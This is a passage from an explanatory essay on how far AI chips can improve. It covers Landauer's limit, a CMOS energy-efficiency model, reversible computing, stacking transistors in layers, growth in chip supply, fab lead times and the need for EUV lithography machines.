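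energy = *k* × *T* × ln 2

Here *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the absolute temperature. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so one joule is enough for about 3 × 10²⁰ erasures.

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) uses this to calculate an efficiency limit for AI chips. An operation on two 8-bit numbers takes in 16 bits and returns 8, so the chip loses at least 8 bits of information. Forethought rounds this up to 10 to allow for intermediate steps, which gives a limit of 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule. Today's chips perform about 10¹³, so they could in principle become about three million times as efficient, which Forethought rounds down to a million.

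No chip built from ordinary transistors could come close. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the energy efficiency of CMOS microprocessors*, estimate how far the present technology could go. CMOS is the standard way of building logic from pairs of n-type and p-type transistors. Their model, published by the research group Epoch AI, adds the energy used by transistors to the energy used by wires:

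energy per operation = *Q* × *N*₁ + *C* × *L* × *N*₂ × *V*²

*Q* is the energy to switch one transistor, and *N*₁ is the number of switches per operation. *C* is the wires' capacitance (the charge they store per volt) per unit of length. *L* is the average length of a wire, *N*₂ is the number of wires the chip charges per operation, and *V* is the voltage.

With values near the middle of their ranges, the wires use more than four times as much energy as the transistors. The transistors use 0.6 × 10⁻¹⁶ joules, assuming 300 switches at 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules each. The wires use 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁶ joules, assuming 300 wires, each 100 nanometres long, at 0.3 volts and 10⁻¹⁰ farads per metre. The University of Cambridge's *Landauer Limit and Reversible Computation* likewise describes the capacitance of the wires as the main problem. Placing transistors closer together shortens the wires, which is one reason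 density still matters for efficiency.

Ho and colleagues drew thousands of combinations from their ranges and took the typical result:

| Chip or limit | Precision | Operations per joule |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 16 bits | 1.4 × 10¹² |
| Ho and colleagues' estimate for CMOS | 16 bits | 2.9 × 10¹⁴ |
| Jalapeño, peak | 4 bits | 1.9 × 10¹³ |
| Ho and colleagues' estimate for CMOS | 4 bits | 5 × 10¹⁵ |
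| Landauer's limit, by Forethought's method | 8 bits | 3 × 10¹⁹ |

The H100 is about 200 times below the CMOS limit at 16 bits. Jalapeño, a much newer chip, is still about 260 times below it at 4 bits. The remaining room for improvement is very uncertain, and Ho and colleagues give a range of 50 to 1,000 times. Forethought rounds their figure of 200 to a hundredfold.

A 200-fold gain would take 43 to 56 years at the 10 to 13% a year that TSMC expects from A14, or 15 years at one doubling every two years. The ultimate limits are therefore too far away to explain why progress is slow today.

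But progress toward a distant limit can still be hard. Much of the possible gain comes from lowering the voltage, because the energy in the wires falls with the square of the voltage. Going from 0.6 to 0.3 volts would cut that energy to a quarter. Leakage has made voltage hard to lower since Dennard scaling ended, and the model doesn't include leakage in any detail. Sandia National Laboratories' *Limits of CMOS and Prospects for Adiabatic/Reversible CMOS* (2023) is much more pessimistic and describes conventional CMOS as fast approaching its practical limits. Sandia's researchers work on an alternative, which gives them some reason to stress the problem, but engineers do meet practical limits first.

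Their alternative is reversible computing. Landauer's limit applies only when a computer erases information, so a circuit that could run every step backwards could avoid the limit and recover most of the energy it puts into its wires. Such a computer could in principle exceed even Forethought's millionfold gain, but reversible circuits have to switch slowly to save energy, and they need extra hardware to keep the information that ordinary chips throw away. Chipmakers would also have to relearn much of chip design.

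### Room for more transistors

Energy limits can't be used to calculate how many transistors fit on a chip. A transistor at N2 is still large compared with an atom. Each gate normally controls one n-type and one p-type transistor, so by imec's cell dimensions each transistor takes up about 3,200 square nanometres. A single layer of silicon covering that area would contain more than 20,000 atoms. At A3, stacking would reduce the area per transistor to about 1,000 square nanometres.

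The switch itself takes up less than half of that area. The rest holds contacts, plus the insulation and gaps that keep neighbouring parts from touching or leaking current into each other. Engineers can't shrink these parts down to a few atoms, but they can often rearrange them, and AI could help find better arrangements.

The larger opportunity is to build upwards. Logic chips keep nearly all their transistors in one thin layer. Flash memory makers already stack well over a hundred layers of cells, which let them keep raising density after the cells became hard to shrink. If logic makers could stack ten layers, density would rise tenfold, equal to 38 years of progress at today's rate.

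Heat and cost make stacking layers much harder for logic than for flash memory. Most flash cells are idle at any moment, while a large share of an AI chip's circuits are active. Ten active layers would give off ten times as much heat as one through the same surface, unless each transistor used a tenth of the energy. Further gains in density may therefore depend on gains in energy efficiency.

Flash makers save money by etching holes through many layers at once. Logic makers would have to print and etch a separate circuit in each layer, so ten layers could cost nearly ten times as much as one. That would raise density without making transistors cheaper, and Moore's original law was about the cheapest transistors. AI might find a cheaper way to build such a stack, but nobody has demonstrated such a method for fast logic.

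### More chips instead of denser chips

The world's supply of AI computing power is growing far faster than transistor density. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, down from about sixfold growth in 2023. Growth may have slowed further recently, but the evidence is too weak to be sure, and buyers may have been waiting for Nvidia's Rubin chips.

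The largest AI supercomputers improved at a similar rate. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that their performance doubled every nine months between 2019 and 2025. The biggest contained more than 100,000 chips and used as much power as a medium-sized city.

Density grows 6.3% a year, or 0.09 doublings, while the computing power sold doubles 1.3 times a year. Even if every gain in density turned directly into computing power, density would explain only about 7% of the growth. The rest comes from more chips, larger chips and better designs.

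Growth in the total computing power of Google's TPUs has come from both more chips and better ones. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom shipped about 65% more TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, while their total computing power doubled. Each chip was therefore about 1.2 times as powerful on average, and the extra chips accounted for nearly three quarters of the doubling. A single quarter in which the mix of models changed is only a rough guide, but it shows that total computing power can grow quickly even when individual chips improve slowly.

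More chips can run more AI researchers, so a feedback loop could continue for a while even if density stopped rising. Because adding chips also increases total computing, rapid growth in AI computing is not evidence that Moore's law has sped up.

Growth in the number of AI chips also has physical limits. For now, AI companies can outbid makers of phones and other products for space in existing fabs. If AI chips used a tenth of the world's advanced wafers and their number nearly doubled every year, they would need all of those wafers within about three and a half years. After that, their number could grow only as fast as the industry built fabs.

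By C.C. Wei's figures, a new fab takes three to five years to reach high volume, so one started in December 2026 would do so between late 2029 and late 2031. If the computing power sold kept doubling every nine months, it would by then be 16 to 100 times today's level. Chipmakers must decide years in advance whether to count on such growth, and a fab that opens during a slump can ruin its owner.

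Lithography machines add to the wait. If each wafer needs 25 EUV exposures and a machine prints 220 wafers an hour for 80% of the time, a fab that starts 50,000 wafers a month would need about ten machines. In November 2022 ASML set a goal of 90 EUV machines a year by 2025 or 2026, which would equip nine such fabs if memory makers bought none. Real fabs probably need more machines, because higher doses slow each exposure.

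Terafab, Elon Musk's planned chip factory, is meant to make a million wafers a month in 2032, the trade magazine Bits&Chips reported in November 2026. On the same assumptions, it would need about 200 EUV machines, which would take ASML more than two years to make even at 90 a year. At $28 billion for every 50,000 wafers a month, the fabs would cost about $560 billion. AI could help plan the buildings and keep the machines running, but ASML and its suppliers would first have to expand their own factories to make the mirrors and light sources.
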